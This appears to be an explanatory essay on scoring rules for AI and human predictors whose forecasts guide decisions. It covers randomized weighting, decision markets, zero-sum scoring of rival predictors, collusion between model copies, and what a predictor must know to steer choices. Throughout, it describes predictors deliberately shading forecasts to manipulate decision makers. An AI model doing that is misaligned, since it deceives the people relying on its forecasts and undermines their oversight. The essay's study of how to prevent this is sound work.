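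The predictor is then indifferent between surgery and the drug, so it has no reason to steer the hospital toward the drug. But a false forecast about surgery still wouldn't lower its expected payment. The hospital can remove this indifference by also paying a small amount for each recovery. The predictor's expected total payment is then highest only when patients get the better treatment and the forecast for it is exact. Unlike the payment in Theorem 4, this works however small the difference between treatments is, because the expected payment for accuracy is no longer higher for one treatment than for another.

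This method avoids the limit on what a score can strictly reward because it uses several outcomes of the same action, while Oesterheld and Conitzer's model has only one. The outcomes also have to be independent. If an infection on the ward harms many patients at once, the formula underestimates how much of the gap is due to chance, so an honest predictor expects a penalty. A company that builds a single power plant can't use the method because it has only one outcome.

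## Does choosing some actions at random remove the incentive?

Under the max rule, the predictor isn't penalized for a false forecast about surgery, because no patient has surgery. A hospital that gives every treatment to at least a few patients can score every forecast. This alone does not stop shading, but Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that shading stops if the hospital also divides each score by the probability with which it chose the treatment. This method, inverse-probability weighting, gives the predictor no stake in whether the treatment succeeds. But the hospital has to commit to sometimes giving a treatment it believes is worse.

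### Random choice without weighting

Suppose two treatments work 50% and 25% of the time. The hospital gives each patient the treatment with the better forecast with probability 0.99, and the other one with probability 0.01. Under the quadratic rule, an honest predictor expects 0.5 from a patient who gets the better treatment and 0.625 from a patient who gets the worse one. Its expected score per patient is

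0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.625 = 0.501.

Now suppose the predictor reports just under 25% for the better treatment and an honest 25% for the worse one. The hospital gives the worse treatment 99% of the time, for an expected score of 0.625. The rest of the time it gives the better treatment, and the false forecast has an expected score of 0.5 − 2(0.25)² = 0.375. The overall expected score is 0.622, which is still higher than the predictor would get by reporting honestly. The outcomes of the few patients given the better treatment do show that its forecast is too low, but they lower the predictor's expected score much less than the other patients raise it.

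More randomness would help. In this example, an honest forecast scores at least as well as the lie once the hospital gives the worse-looking treatment to a third of its patients. If the treatments worked 30% and 29% of the time, the hospital would have to give the worse-looking one to about 49% of patients, which is close to ignoring the forecasts. Under a different decision rule, the incentive to lie can remain even with a lot of randomness. Boeken and colleagues consider treatments with the same 50% and 25% success rates and a decision maker who picks at random a third of the time. The rest of the time, the decision maker chooses the 25% treatment only if its forecast is at least 40% and the other forecast is at most 40%. The predictor then scores better by reporting 40% for both than by telling the truth.

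### Dividing by the probability

With weighting, a predictor that reports the table P receives

S(P(a), ω) / R(P, a)

when the hospital gives treatment a and sees outcome ω. R(P, a) is the probability with which the hospital chose a. To find the expected score, multiply the expected score for each treatment by the chance that the hospital gives it, and add up:

Σ R(P, a) × S(P(a), Q(a)) / R(P, a) = Σ S(P(a), Q(a)).

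The hospital gives each treatment with some probability and divides the treatment's score by that probability, so the probability cancels. The predictor's expected score is therefore the sum of its ordinary expected scores for all the treatments, as if the hospital had tested every forecast. The predictor can still change which treatment patients get, but this no longer changes its expected score. Each term in the sum is highest when the predictor reports its belief about that treatment.

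| Reports for the better and worse treatments | Patients given the better treatment | Expected score, unweighted | Expected score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 99% | 0.501 | 1.125 |
| just under 25%, and 25% | 1% | 0.622 | 1.000 |

The worse treatment is still easier to predict, but the predictor's expected score for it is now the full 0.625 whether the hospital gives it often or rarely. The predictor therefore gains nothing by lying, and lying lowers its expected score for the better treatment from 0.5 to 0.375.

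Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark by that chance. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

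Weighting also fixes the incentive in the decision market for software developers, where the trader agreed with the market's 80% for developer B but put developer A at 70% instead of 60%. With weighting, the trader gains 0.02 on average by correcting the forecast for A, whoever the manager hires, and loses 0.024 on average by pushing the forecast for B down to 69% so that the manager hires A. The guarantee covers each forecast separately, so a trader who can trade several times may still mislead other traders early on and profit from correcting their forecasts later.

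### Why every action needs some chance

A decision rule has full support if it gives every action a positive probability after every possible table of forecasts. Chen and colleagues call a decision rule and a score a strictly proper pair if the expected score of a forecast does not depend on the decision and only the honest forecast maximizes it. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that the decision rule in every strictly proper pair has full support.

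The proof uses the same argument as the company's wind forecast example. If the hospital has no chance of giving the drug, two predictors who disagree only about the drug expect the same score from any forecast, so an honest forecast can't be the only best one for both.

Theorem 4.2 describes all the scores that work. A pair is strictly proper if and only if the rule has full support and the score has the form

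G(P) − Σ P·G′(P) + G′(a, ω) / R(a),

where G is a strictly convex function of the whole table, the sum runs over all its entries, G′(a, ω) is the slope of G with respect to the entry for action a and outcome ω, and R(a) is the probability of the chosen action. This is the formula for ordinary proper rules with one change, the division in the last term. Dividing an ordinary score by the probability is the special case in which G adds up the honest expected scores of all the rows. Other choices of G give other scores, but none of them avoids the division.

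With a single predictor, there are a few exceptions to the need for full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a rule that chooses each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. The predictor scores 2Σp − Σp² after a success and −Σp² after a failure, with sums over the forecasts for all actions. With treatments that work 50% and 25% of the time, honest forecasts give two thirds of patients the better treatment, and the predictor's expected score is 0.3125. If it reports 25% for both, its expected score is 0.25. A treatment with a forecast of exactly 0% is never chosen under this rule, yet honesty is still strictly best. Chen and colleagues show in Theorem 4.3 that sets of forecasts that leave an action with no chance are rare, because an arbitrarily small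 change to any of them can give every action some chance.

This example has no large weights because the rule often gives the worse treatment. But this also means fewer patients recover, about 42% compared with 50% if everyone had the better treatment.

The predictor does not need to know the probabilities in advance. The hospital can read the forecasts first, choose any probabilities above zero for the actions, and then use those probabilities in the scoring. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters only have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

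### Large weights and noisy scores

When the hospital chooses a treatment with probability 0.01, it multiplies the score by 100. In the example with success rates of 50% and 25%, an honest predictor usually scores about 0.51. For about one patient in a hundred, it scores 87.5 if the rare treatment fails or -12.5 if it works. Weighting raises the standard deviation of its score per patient from 0.05 to 7.5.

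Noise in the scores doesn't change a risk-neutral predictor's incentive, but it makes honest and dishonest predictors hard to tell apart. The shading predictor's expected score is 0.125 lower per patient than the honest predictor's, and the hospital would have to treat about 24,000 patients under each predictor before the gap between their average scores reached two standard errors. A predictor that learns by trial and error from its own scores would face the same noise.

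The hospital can reduce the noise somewhat by subtracting 0.5 from every score before dividing, which lowers the standard deviation to 4.5. This doesn't change the incentives, because it lowers the expected score by 0.5 per treatment whatever the predictor reports.

The payments also have to fit a budget. Chen and colleagues (2011) prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss is unlimited if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore propose setting each action's minimum probability to the largest unweighted payment the decision maker might owe for it, divided by the budget. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the best forecast.

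For example, suppose a decision market opens at 50% for both treatments and closes at 50% for the first and 25% for the second, and one point of quadratic score is worth $1,000. Before weighting, the hospital could owe at most $375 for the second forecast. With a budget of $10,000, it has to choose the second treatment with a probability of at least 3.75%. To lower that probability to 1%, it would need a budget of $37,500.

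### When the probabilities are uncertain

Weighting only works if the hospital divides by the actual probability of giving the treatment. Suppose it intends to give the worse-looking treatment with probability 0.02, but its doctors quietly override half of those choices. The actual probability is then 0.01, while the hospital still divides by 0.02. An honest predictor's expected score is 0.818 and a shading predictor's is 0.819, so there is again an incentive to mislead.

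Many decisions have no stated probability. When a doctor reads the forecasts and then uses judgment, the hospital can only estimate how likely the choice was. Boeken and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the weighted score would be enough, but that it is unclear whether one exists. In their simulations, they estimated the probabilities from how often each action was taken. This biased the scores in small samples, but the bias shrank as the samples grew.

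### Taking actions that look terrible

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty. To run the market for software developers, the manager must be willing to hire the slower developer occasionally, which their 2011 paper calls "simply not credible behavior". By the time the random draw picks the slower developer, the manager already has the forecasts and gains nothing by keeping the promise to follow the draw. If the traders expect the manager to draw again, the slower developer's chance of being hired is zero, and by Theorem 4.1 the traders no longer have an incentive to be honest.

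How serious this is depends on how much harm a bad draw does. With treatments that work 50% and 25% of the time, giving the worse-looking one to 1% of patients loses one recovery per 400 patients. A website that tests two page layouts on its visitors risks even less, and it makes the choice so often that following the rule is routine. A hospital that is already running a randomized trial has committed to random assignment for other reasons. In all these cases, the decision maker is willing to take any of the actions before it asks for predictions.

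If a company will build only one power plant, however, a 1% draw could commit it for decades to turbines that it expects to lose money. Where lives depend on the choice, even a rare draw may be unacceptable. In Hudson's intensive-care example, a hospital that gave ordinary care to 1% of 10,000 patients would lose about 70 people to remove its predictor's incentive to mislead. Random choice would also be unsafe for the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose for AI agents, since the software would sometimes have to carry out an action it had just judged too dangerous.

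The decision maker could remove dangerous actions before asking for forecasts, but it often needs them to know which actions are dangerous. If several predictors are scored against each other, it can limit the random choice to actions it finds acceptable. It could also test forecasts on past decisions that people made without the predictor, as developers do when they train on fixed historical data.

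### Scoring the gap between forecast and outcomes

Boeken and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't need the probabilities. Their penalty subtracts an estimate of the part of the score due to chance. This is one case of scoring a forecast by its divergence, which is the expected score of an honest forecast for the action taken minus the expected score of the forecast given.

When there are several treatments, the hospital calculates a penalty for each and averages the penalties, weighting each by its number of patients. Any unbiased estimate of the divergence gives the right incentive, however small the sample or noisy the estimate (Boeken and colleagues, Corollary 1).

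If every treatment has some chance of being chosen, the predictor does strictly best by reporting honestly on all of them. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, an honest predictor expects a penalty of zero, while one that reports just under 25% for the better treatment expects 0.01 × 0.25², or about 0.0006. This incentive to be honest is very weak because the hospital doesn't give the rare cases extra weight, but the predictor gains nothing by steering.

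This method needs at least two patients on each treatment whose forecast the hospital wants to check. If one treatment goes to 1% of patients, the hospital must treat about 470 patients to have a 95% chance of giving it to at least two. The patients also have to be alike, because the estimate treats them as repeated trials of the same forecast. The method still works if doctors override some of the random choices, provided that their reasons are unrelated to how well a patient is likely to respond.

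For numerical outcomes, Boeken and colleagues use the energy score, which is the same as the CRPS when the outcome is a single number. The decision maker estimates how unpredictable an action is from the average distance between its observed outcomes. The farmer choosing between two kinds of wheat would then need just two or more fields of each kind, rather than long records of how much each yield varies.

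### Randomized decisions in practice

*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) found very few applications of decision markets and only two earlier laboratory or online experiments on them. One of these, *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017), used Hanson's original design, in which traders lose no money by manipulating the markets for actions that are rejected. The amount of manipulation depended on how simple the market was.

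ElKashef ran laboratory markets in which participants received private signals about the contents of urns. Participants first traded on one urn in an ordinary prediction market, then on two urns in decision markets with different decision rules. Prices depended mainly on the signals, so the markets pooled what participants knew. How they pooled it varied with the decision rule, and ElKashef concludes that it matters whether the rule gives traders a reason to be honest.

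*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tested strictly proper decision scores on learning programs instead of people. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees some facts about each case, chooses an action and finds out only how that action turned out. In the simulations, each program held part of the relevant information and reported probabilities to a decision market that chose its actions at random. The scores were enough for the programs to learn to solve the problem together.

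The largest test with real decisions was about choosing which published experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate. The traders knew that the organizers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random. The prices were informative, as 83% of the top group replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom group.

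Each of the 17 studies in the middle therefore had a 2 in 17 chance of selection. If the organizers voided the markets for studies they didn't repeat, a trader would usually earn nothing from knowing something about one of these studies, and could gain by pushing its price toward either end. Weighting would remove that incentive by multiplying the scores for those studies by 8.5, a far smaller factor than 100. The commitment is also easy to believe, because repeating a study with a middling price is reasonable anyway.

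## Does competition between predictors remove the incentive?

A decision maker can get honest forecasts by choosing actions at random, but some of those choices will be bad. Competition between predictors might produce honest forecasts with fewer bad decisions, if a predictor could gain by exposing a rival's false forecast. This depends on how the decision maker scores them. Decision markets pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast, but traders can still profit from misleading the decision maker. Hudson's zero-sum scoring rewards each predictor for beating rivals that report at the same time. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, this removes the incentive to mislead, and the decision maker can take the best action every time.

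### Markets that pay for improvement

Hanson's original design voids every trade on an action the decision maker rejects, so a trader could gain by misleading the manager about the two software developers.

Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which a company chooses between solar and wind. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company builds wind turbines and the trader earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also cuts the wind forecast to zero, the company builds solar. The market voids the false wind forecast, and the trader expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

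This lie works only if nobody well informed trades afterwards. A later trader who knew wind's true chance could put the forecast back to 2/5. The company would then build turbines, the later trader would earn 0.32, and the liar would lose 0.32 for making the wind forecast worse.

Othman and Sandholm give an example of a trade that later traders have no reason to undo. Project A succeeds 80% of the time and project B 75%, but the market prices them at 80% and 20%. Suppose a share in B pays $1 if B succeeds, the market refunds it if the decision maker chooses A, and the price rises steadily by $1 per share bought. A trader who pushes B's price from $0.20 to just above $0.80 buys 0.6 shares at an average of $0.50. The decision maker now chooses B, so each share is worth $0.75 and the trader expects to gain $0.15.

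A second trader who knows that B's chance is 75% can't profit from correcting its price. Selling B down to 75% would make A look better, so the decision maker would choose A and the market would refund the sale. Selling only a little, so that B stayed above 80%, would earn almost nothing. A's price is already right, so trading A offers no profit either. The decision maker therefore chooses the worse project even if every trader knows which one is better.

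Much larger errors can survive in the same way. Suppose the market prices solar correctly at 2/3 but opens wind at 90%, though everyone knows wind's true chance is 10%. Under the quadratic rule, a trader can earn 0.64 by lowering wind to just above 2/3. Lowering it further would earn nothing, because the company would build solar. So the company builds turbines that have a 10% chance of making a profit. Any trader could prevent this at almost no cost by raising solar's price slightly, but the market doesn't pay anyone to do it.

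Like the software developers, these traders aren't drawn to predictable actions. A trader prefers the action whose current price is furthest from the truth, because correcting that price earns the most. This is because the decision maker pays for the market's total improvement on the opening forecasts, which may be much worse for some actions than others.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites Othman and Sandholm's result as evidence that mechanisms of this kind are hard to use for real decisions. In the laboratory, though, Teschner and colleagues found manipulation only when a trader was alone, could move prices far enough, and knew that the decision was certain or nearly certain to follow the prices. Adding a second trader made manipulation risky, and it stopped. They present this as a contrast with the theory. Their finding fits the solar and wind example, where a later trader can profit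 at the liar's expense, better than the example of the two projects, where no later trader can.

### Scoring predictors against their rivals

Hudson drops the opening forecast and has all the predictors report at once. Each one's score is its ordinary score for the action taken, minus the average of its rivals' ordinary scores for that action:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, ω) − Σ s(pⱼ, ω) / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of predictors, the sum runs over predictor i's rivals, s is a strictly proper rule such as the quadratic one, and pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action the decision maker took. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's. The scores always sum to zero. The decision maker can add a fixed payment for taking part, since it doesn't depend on anyone's report.

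A predictor can't change its rivals' forecasts, so for any given action it does best by forecasting honestly. A more predictable outcome would raise its score, but it would raise the scores of equally accurate rivals by the same amount. Suppose the hospital is choosing between surgery, which works 60% of the time, and the drug, which works 5% of the time. An honest predictor with one honest rival has an expected net score of 0.52 − 0.52 = 0 if the hospital chooses surgery and 0.905 − 0.905 = 0 if it chooses the drug, so it gains nothing by making the outcome more or less predictable.

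The hospital also has to decide what to do when its predictors disagree. In Hudson's main result, it believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and chooses the treatment with the best of these forecasts. Hudson calls this the optimistic-max rule in an early version of the paper.

| First predictor: surgery, drug | Second predictor: surgery, drug | Hospital gives | First predictor expects | Second predictor expects |
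|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 5% | 60%, 5% | surgery | 0 | 0 |
| 4%, 5% | 60%, 5% | surgery | −0.627 | 0.627 |
| 60%, 61% | 60%, 5% | drug | −0.627 | 0.627 |
| 4%, 5% | 4%, 5% | drug | 0 | 0 |

The second row contains the lie that earned a lone predictor 0.385. Here the lie does not change the treatment, and the predictor that tells it is worse off. In the last row, both predictors tell the lie and the hospital gives the drug, but neither predictor gains, and either could earn 0.627 by switching to the truth.

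### Why a shared lie can't last

Hudson's Theorem 2 concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. If there are at least two predictors and they all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the hospital gives the best treatment and every predictor forecasts that treatment honestly. It is always an equilibrium for all predictors to report honestly on every treatment.

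The proof first shows that every predictor expects a score of zero in equilibrium. An honest predictor can't expect less than zero, because no rival's forecast for the chosen treatment can have a higher expected score than its own. A predictor with a negative expected score would therefore do better by being honest, so no predictor has one in equilibrium. Since the scores add up to zero, no predictor has a positive expected score either.

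The next step rules out exaggeration. Suppose some predictor gives the drug a 70% chance, more than the true 60% for surgery. The hospital will then choose a treatment because of a forecast above 60%, and that forecast must be false, since no treatment works more than 60% of the time. Another predictor could forecast the chosen treatment honestly without changing the decision, because the hospital would still believe the exaggerated figure. If the hospital gives the drug because of the 70% forecast, an honest rival expects a score of 2(0.65)² = 0.845, which contradicts the result that everyone expects a score of zero.

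The last step rules out shading. If one predictor understates surgery, any other predictor could report the honest forecast of 60%. Nobody is forecasting more than 60% for any option, so the hospital would choose surgery, and the honest predictor would again expect a positive score. The only remaining possibility is that every predictor forecasts surgery honestly and the hospital chooses it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the drug, which no patient takes. A predictor has no reason to lie about it, though, and Hudson shows that the lie can't be too large. If a forecast for a rejected treatment is far enough from the truth, a rival can exaggerate that treatment enough to have it chosen and still be more accurate. Suppose the treatments work 60% and 55% of the time. A forecast below 50% for the second can't be part of an equilibrium, because a rival could forecast slightly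 over 60% for it, which is closer to 55%. For the drug that works 5% of the time, this limit is useless under the quadratic rule, because the exaggeration would have to be enormous. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0% can't be part of an equilibrium, because the score falls without limit if the drug works.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring can do this while treating all outcomes, actions and predictors alike (Theorem 6 in the early version of the paper, Theorem 5 in the published one). G can't be constant under a strictly proper rule, so something outside the predictor's control has to cancel the differences between actions, and the rivals' scores do this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when people build AI predictors, so someone would have to add the zero-sum score on purpose. The theorem doesn't exclude rules that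 treat outcomes differently, such as paying one predictor with shares in the result.

### Averaging the forecasts

A hospital that gets a forecast of 4% from one predictor and 60% from another may not want to ignore the first. Under Hudson's Theorem 3, it can average the forecasts instead, provided that there are only two predictors and the hospital's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Independence means that if the hospital prefers one gamble to another, it still does after mixing both in the same proportions with a third. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies this axiom.

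With only two predictors, one can always outweigh the other. If they report 4% and 60% for surgery, the average is 32%, so surgery still beats the drug, and the honest predictor receives 0.627.

Larger groups can sustain false reports. Suppose surgery works 60% of the time and the drug 12%, and all ten of the hospital's predictors report 0% for surgery and 12% for the drug. Even if one of them reported 100% for surgery and 0% for the drug, the averages would be 10% and 10.8%, and the hospital would still give the drug. No single predictor can change the decision, so none gains by telling the truth about surgery, and the false reports are an equilibrium. With three predictors, the same equilibrium requires a drug that works more than half the time.

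If nine of the ten predictors switched to honest reports together, the hospital would choose surgery and the nine would profit at the expense of the tenth. Hudson proves that averaging works for groups of any size if predictors can cooperate like this. The hospital can also solve the problem by picking one predictor at random and giving the treatment that predictor rates highest. A lone honest predictor would then determine the treatment one time in ten, and would earn 0.72 each time. In equilibrium all the predictors favour the best treatment, so the hospital always gives it.

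### Honest forecasts for rejected actions

Sometimes the forecasts for rejected actions matter too. Hudson gives the example of developers training an AI system that proposes actions. They can carry out only one, so they have a predictor evaluate the rest. If the predictor's forecasts were biased towards predictable actions, the system would learn to propose those instead of the ones the developers wanted.

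A decision maker can reward honesty about every action by choosing, whenever possible, one on which the predictors disagree. A lie would then be tested unless all the predictors told it, and in that case any one of them could score better by telling the truth. In equilibrium they never disagree, and the decision maker takes the best action. But real forecasts always differ a little. If two predictors gave surgery 60% and 60.1%, and the drug 5% and 5.1%, this rule would give the hospital no reason to prefer surgery. Hudson acknowledges that slight errors would make the choice effectively random.

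A more practical method uses a small amount of randomness. Hudson shows that a hospital with rival predictors, unlike one with a single predictor, can choose randomly among only the treatments it would be willing to give if it knew the truth. It doesn't need to weight the scores, because honest rivals expect a score of zero for every treatment, however often the hospital gives it.

Suppose three treatments work 60%, 50% and 5% of the time. The hospital gives the one with the highest forecast to 98% of patients and divides the rest among any others forecast to be within 15 points of it. With accurate forecasts, the second treatment goes to 2% of patients and the third to nobody. If both predictors forecast 5% for the second treatment to keep it from being used, either could report 50% instead and gain 2(0.45)² × 0.02, or about 0.008 per patient. The incentive for fine accuracy is weaker, because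 a 10-point error in the forecast for the second treatment loses only 0.0004 per patient.

The result requires the draw to meet certain conditions. Improving a treatment's forecast must never remove that treatment from the draw, and worsening it must never remove a different one. Changing an excluded treatment's forecast must not affect the others as long as that treatment stays excluded. Any equilibrium then leads to the same probabilities as complete knowledge of the truth would. This would suit a decision maker who can't accept even a rare disaster, since they never have to carry out an action they believe to be disastrous.

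### Predictors that know different things

Each of these results assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The scheme can fail badly when they don't, and Hudson calls loosening this assumption a valuable next step.

Suppose a hospital chooses the treatment with the highest forecast from either of two predictors. The first predictor knows that surgery works 60% of the time and the drug 5%. The second knows almost nothing and reports 49% for surgery and 50% for the drug. If the first reports honestly, the hospital chooses surgery, and the first expects to outscore its rival by 2(0.11)² = 0.024. If it instead reports 4% for surgery, the highest forecast is the rival's 50% for the drug, so the hospital gives the drug. The first predictor's forecast for the drug is accurate and its rival's is off by 45 points, so its expected lead rises to 2(0.45)² = 0.405. The hospital would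 make the same choices if it averaged the forecasts.

The poorly informed rival now has the same role as the opening price in a decision market. The better predictor prefers actions on which its rival is most wrong. This needn't favour predictable actions, but it does here, because a rival that gives every outcome a probability near 50% is most wrong about nearly certain outcomes.

Another problem arises when each predictor is honest and neither is simply worse. The hospital's decision depends on all the reports, so its choice of treatment carries information about what the other predictors knew. Suppose everyone knows that a drug works 65% of the time, while surgery works either 80% or 40% of the time, with equal probability. Only the first predictor knows which, so the second's honest forecast for surgery is 60%. The hospital uses the higher forecast for each treatment. If the first predictor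 reports 80% for surgery, the hospital chooses surgery. If it reports 40%, the highest forecast for surgery is the second predictor's 60%, so the hospital gives the drug.

The hospital therefore scores the 60% forecast only when the correct forecast is 80%. The second predictor can raise its expected score from −0.04 to about −0.02 by reporting just under 65%. Reporting more than 65% would cause surgery in the cases where surgery is the worse choice. The distortion doesn't harm patients in this example, but the forecast no longer matches what the predictor believes.

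Hudson looked for a rule that would make honesty optimal when predictors have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. Hudson conjectures that predictors who start from the same assumptions and make public forecasts over several rounds could converge on what they would believe if they pooled their information. The conjecture is unproven because a predictor might mislead its rivals in the early rounds to make their later errors larger.

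### When the decision maker won't follow the rule

In equilibrium, predictors agree about the best action, so the hospital never has to choose between forecasts of 4% and 60% for surgery. But predictors have no incentive to shade their forecasts because they expect the hospital would believe the 60% if it had to choose. If they doubt this, the incentive changes, much as it does when a decision maker is unlikely to follow through on a random draw.

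It is hard to keep a promise to believe the most favourable forecast. If one predictor warns that an action will be catastrophic and another says it is safe, the rule requires the decision maker to act on the second forecast. The rule also selects the most optimistic of the predictors' honest mistakes. Suppose ten treatments each work 50% of the time, and two predictors forecast every treatment with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the twenty forecasts will average about 69%. If the hospital first averaged the two forecasts for each treatment, the highest result would average about 61%.

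A cautious decision maker might instead believe the least favourable forecast, for example by rejecting any action that either predictor calls dangerous. The proof then fails. If one predictor puts surgery at 4%, the hospital gives the drug whatever the other reports. Both predictors score zero, so the lie doesn't lower the liar's score, and an honest rival can't raise its own score by exposing it. Lying doesn't raise a predictor's score either, but any slight reason to prefer the drug would be enough to make one of them block surgery. Averaging the two forecasts is a compromise that keeps the guarantee, as long as both predictors know the truth.

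### Collusion and copies of one model

Two predictors that coordinate can't raise their combined score, which is always zero. If both report 4% for surgery, each expects the same score as if both had been honest. They would therefore need another motive to collude, such as a side payment or an interest in the drug, and each could gain 0.627 by betraying the other. A larger group can't expect to gain at the expense of an honest outsider who knows the true probabilities, because no forecast has a better expected score than the true one.

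Zero-sum scoring still gives a predictor a reason to make its rivals wrong if it can affect the world by means other than its forecasts. If its rivals all expect a certain candidate to win an election, it could bribe that candidate to withdraw and forecast the opponent's victory. Hudson replies that a system that only makes predictions has, by default, no other way to act.

An AI developer could use one model for both predictors, as Hudson did in training experiments. Copies have the same information, which solves much of the problem of unequal knowledge. Treutlein, who developed the first version of the proposal with Hudson, sees no reason in principle against it. The copies have the same objective, so they don't need separate roles, and developers could train the model against itself, as they do with programs that learn games. But the copies would share the model's mistakes, so if it underestimates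 surgery by mistake, neither copy will correct the other.

Competition is also less clearly defined between copies of the same predictor. If two copies always report the same table, both score zero, whether the table is true or false. The proof assumes that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed, and so calculates a gain of 0.627 from reporting the truth about surgery. A copy that assumed the other would make the same change would calculate no gain. The proof therefore needs predictors that follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. Hudson regards ensuring this as an open problem. In training, the developer can impose the assumption by holding the rival's score constant while adjusting the model. Treutlein does this because the objective would otherwise always be zero and the model would learn nothing.

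Treutlein also points out a problem with gradient descent, the usual training method, which improves a model's score through many tiny changes. Because the decision maker chooses between separate actions, a tiny change in a forecast almost never changes the choice. Gradient descent would therefore improve the forecast for the action currently chosen and ignore any effect on the choice. It wouldn't teach the model to steer, but it also wouldn't correct a false forecast that keeps a good action from being chosen. Treutlein suggests exploring all the actions during training, or using a method that tries larger changes, such as random search. With zero-sum scoring, the best result such a search could find would still be honest forecasting, whereas a search for the highest ordinary accuracy score could end in steering.

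### Giving two predictors different jobs

When Hudson first proposed zero-sum scoring, Caspar Oesterheld asked what it could do that a simpler use of two predictors could not. In his alternative, the first predictor recommends an action and receives a reward proportional to how good the outcome is. The second forecasts the outcome of the recommended action and receives an ordinary proper score. The second can't influence the choice, because the first has already made it, and the first gains nothing from predictability. The decision maker gets the best action and a full forecast of its outcome, and the two predictors can have completely different information.

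This last point is a serious advantage. If a well-informed predictor recommends the treatment and a poorly informed one forecasts its result, the patients still get surgery, while under zero-sum scoring the same pair could lead the hospital to the drug. (The better-informed predictor's knowledge is lost to the forecast, although Oesterheld suggests letting the second predictor see the first one's estimate.)

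Hudson replied that the alternative requires the decision maker to specify a utility function in order to reward the first predictor. He argued that anyone who could do that well could train an AI system to maximize the function directly and wouldn't need a predictor. Oesterheld answered that the decision maker doesn't have to write the function down in advance, and only has to judge the one outcome that occurs and reward the predictor accordingly. Under zero-sum scoring, the decision maker has the harder task of comparing whole distributions over outcomes that haven't happened. He worried that this would reward predictors for finding actions whose forecasts look good to a human reader, rather than actions that are good.

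Hudson thought it safer for people to see the forecasts and choose for themselves than to have a payment formula in effect choose for them. But Oesterheld pointed out that people could choose for themselves under either scheme. A decision maker can ask one predictor for the whole table of forecasts, choose from it, and then pay in shares of the result.

Oesterheld is right that neither scheme takes the choice away from the decision maker, but they give predictors different incentives. A predictor paid according to the decision maker's judgment of the outcome gains from anything that makes that judgment more favorable. Hudson objects that such payments can fail when an outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report them. Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor's payment depends only on the forecasts and on which outcome occurred, regardless of whether anyone likes that outcome.

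Oesterheld conceded that zero-sum scoring has one advantage, which he considered minor. It works for any decision maker who can rank the distributions consistently, while paying in shares works only for those who maximize expected utility. Zero-sum scoring could therefore serve the hospital that would rather draw lots for its single dose, because two predictors scored against each other have no reason to hide the lottery. No payment to a single predictor can reliably satisfy that preference.

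## What must a predictor know about its role to exploit it?

In the examples so far, the predictor knows how the decision maker will use its forecasts. Without that knowledge, it would have had no reason to forecast 4% for surgery. Training might select a predictor that steers decisions without understanding why its forecasts score well, but a predictor needs some knowledge of its role to shade its forecasts deliberately.

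### Four things to know

To shade a forecast deliberately, a predictor must know that:

1. its forecasts determine which action the decision maker takes;
2. the decision maker prefers certain outcomes, and which ones;
3. the decision maker won't score the forecasts for rejected actions;
4. the query is about a decision that is still open, and not about a case from historical records.

A predictor needs to know what the decision maker wants to know which way to distort its forecast. Suppose a hospital asks how likely each of two drugs is to lower a patient's blood pressure, and the predictor believes the chances are 50% and 25%. Under the quadratic rule, it expects a higher score if the patient takes the second drug. If the hospital wants the pressure to fall, the predictor can report just under 25% for the first drug so that the hospital chooses the second, raising the predictor's expected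 score from 0.5 to 0.625. If the patient's blood pressure is already too low, the hospital would choose the second drug after an honest forecast, and the same lie would make it choose the first, lowering the expected score from 0.625 to 0.375. The lie gains 0.125 if the predictor has guessed the hospital's preference correctly and loses 0.25 if it hasn't, so lying raises its expected score only if it is more than two-thirds sure of its guess.

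The predictor also has to believe that the forecast for the rejected drug will probably go unscored. If the hospital could learn what that drug would have done, perhaps from a trial on similar patients, it could score both forecasts. Lying would then lower the predictor's expected total by 0.125, the same amount it adds when the rejected forecast goes unscored. So lying raises the expected total only if the predictor thinks the hospital is less than 50% likely to score both.

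### What an ordinary request reveals

A capable forecaster can work out most of this without being told. If a doctor asks, "Which treatment should we give this patient?", the forecaster can tell from the wording that the choice is still open and that the doctor's team will make it. Doctors nearly always want patients to recover. If the options are surgery and a drug, the patient will usually get only one, so the outcome can test only the forecast for that treatment.

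Other requests reveal less.

| Request | Will the forecasts affect a choice? | Which outcome is preferred? | Is the decision still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which treatment should we give this patient? | Almost certainly | Recovery | Yes |
| What is this patient's chance of recovery with surgery, and with the drug? | Probably | Recovery | Probably |
| How likely is outcome A after treatment 1, and after treatment 2? | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
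| A patient had surgery in March 2019. How likely was recovery? | No | Recovery | No |

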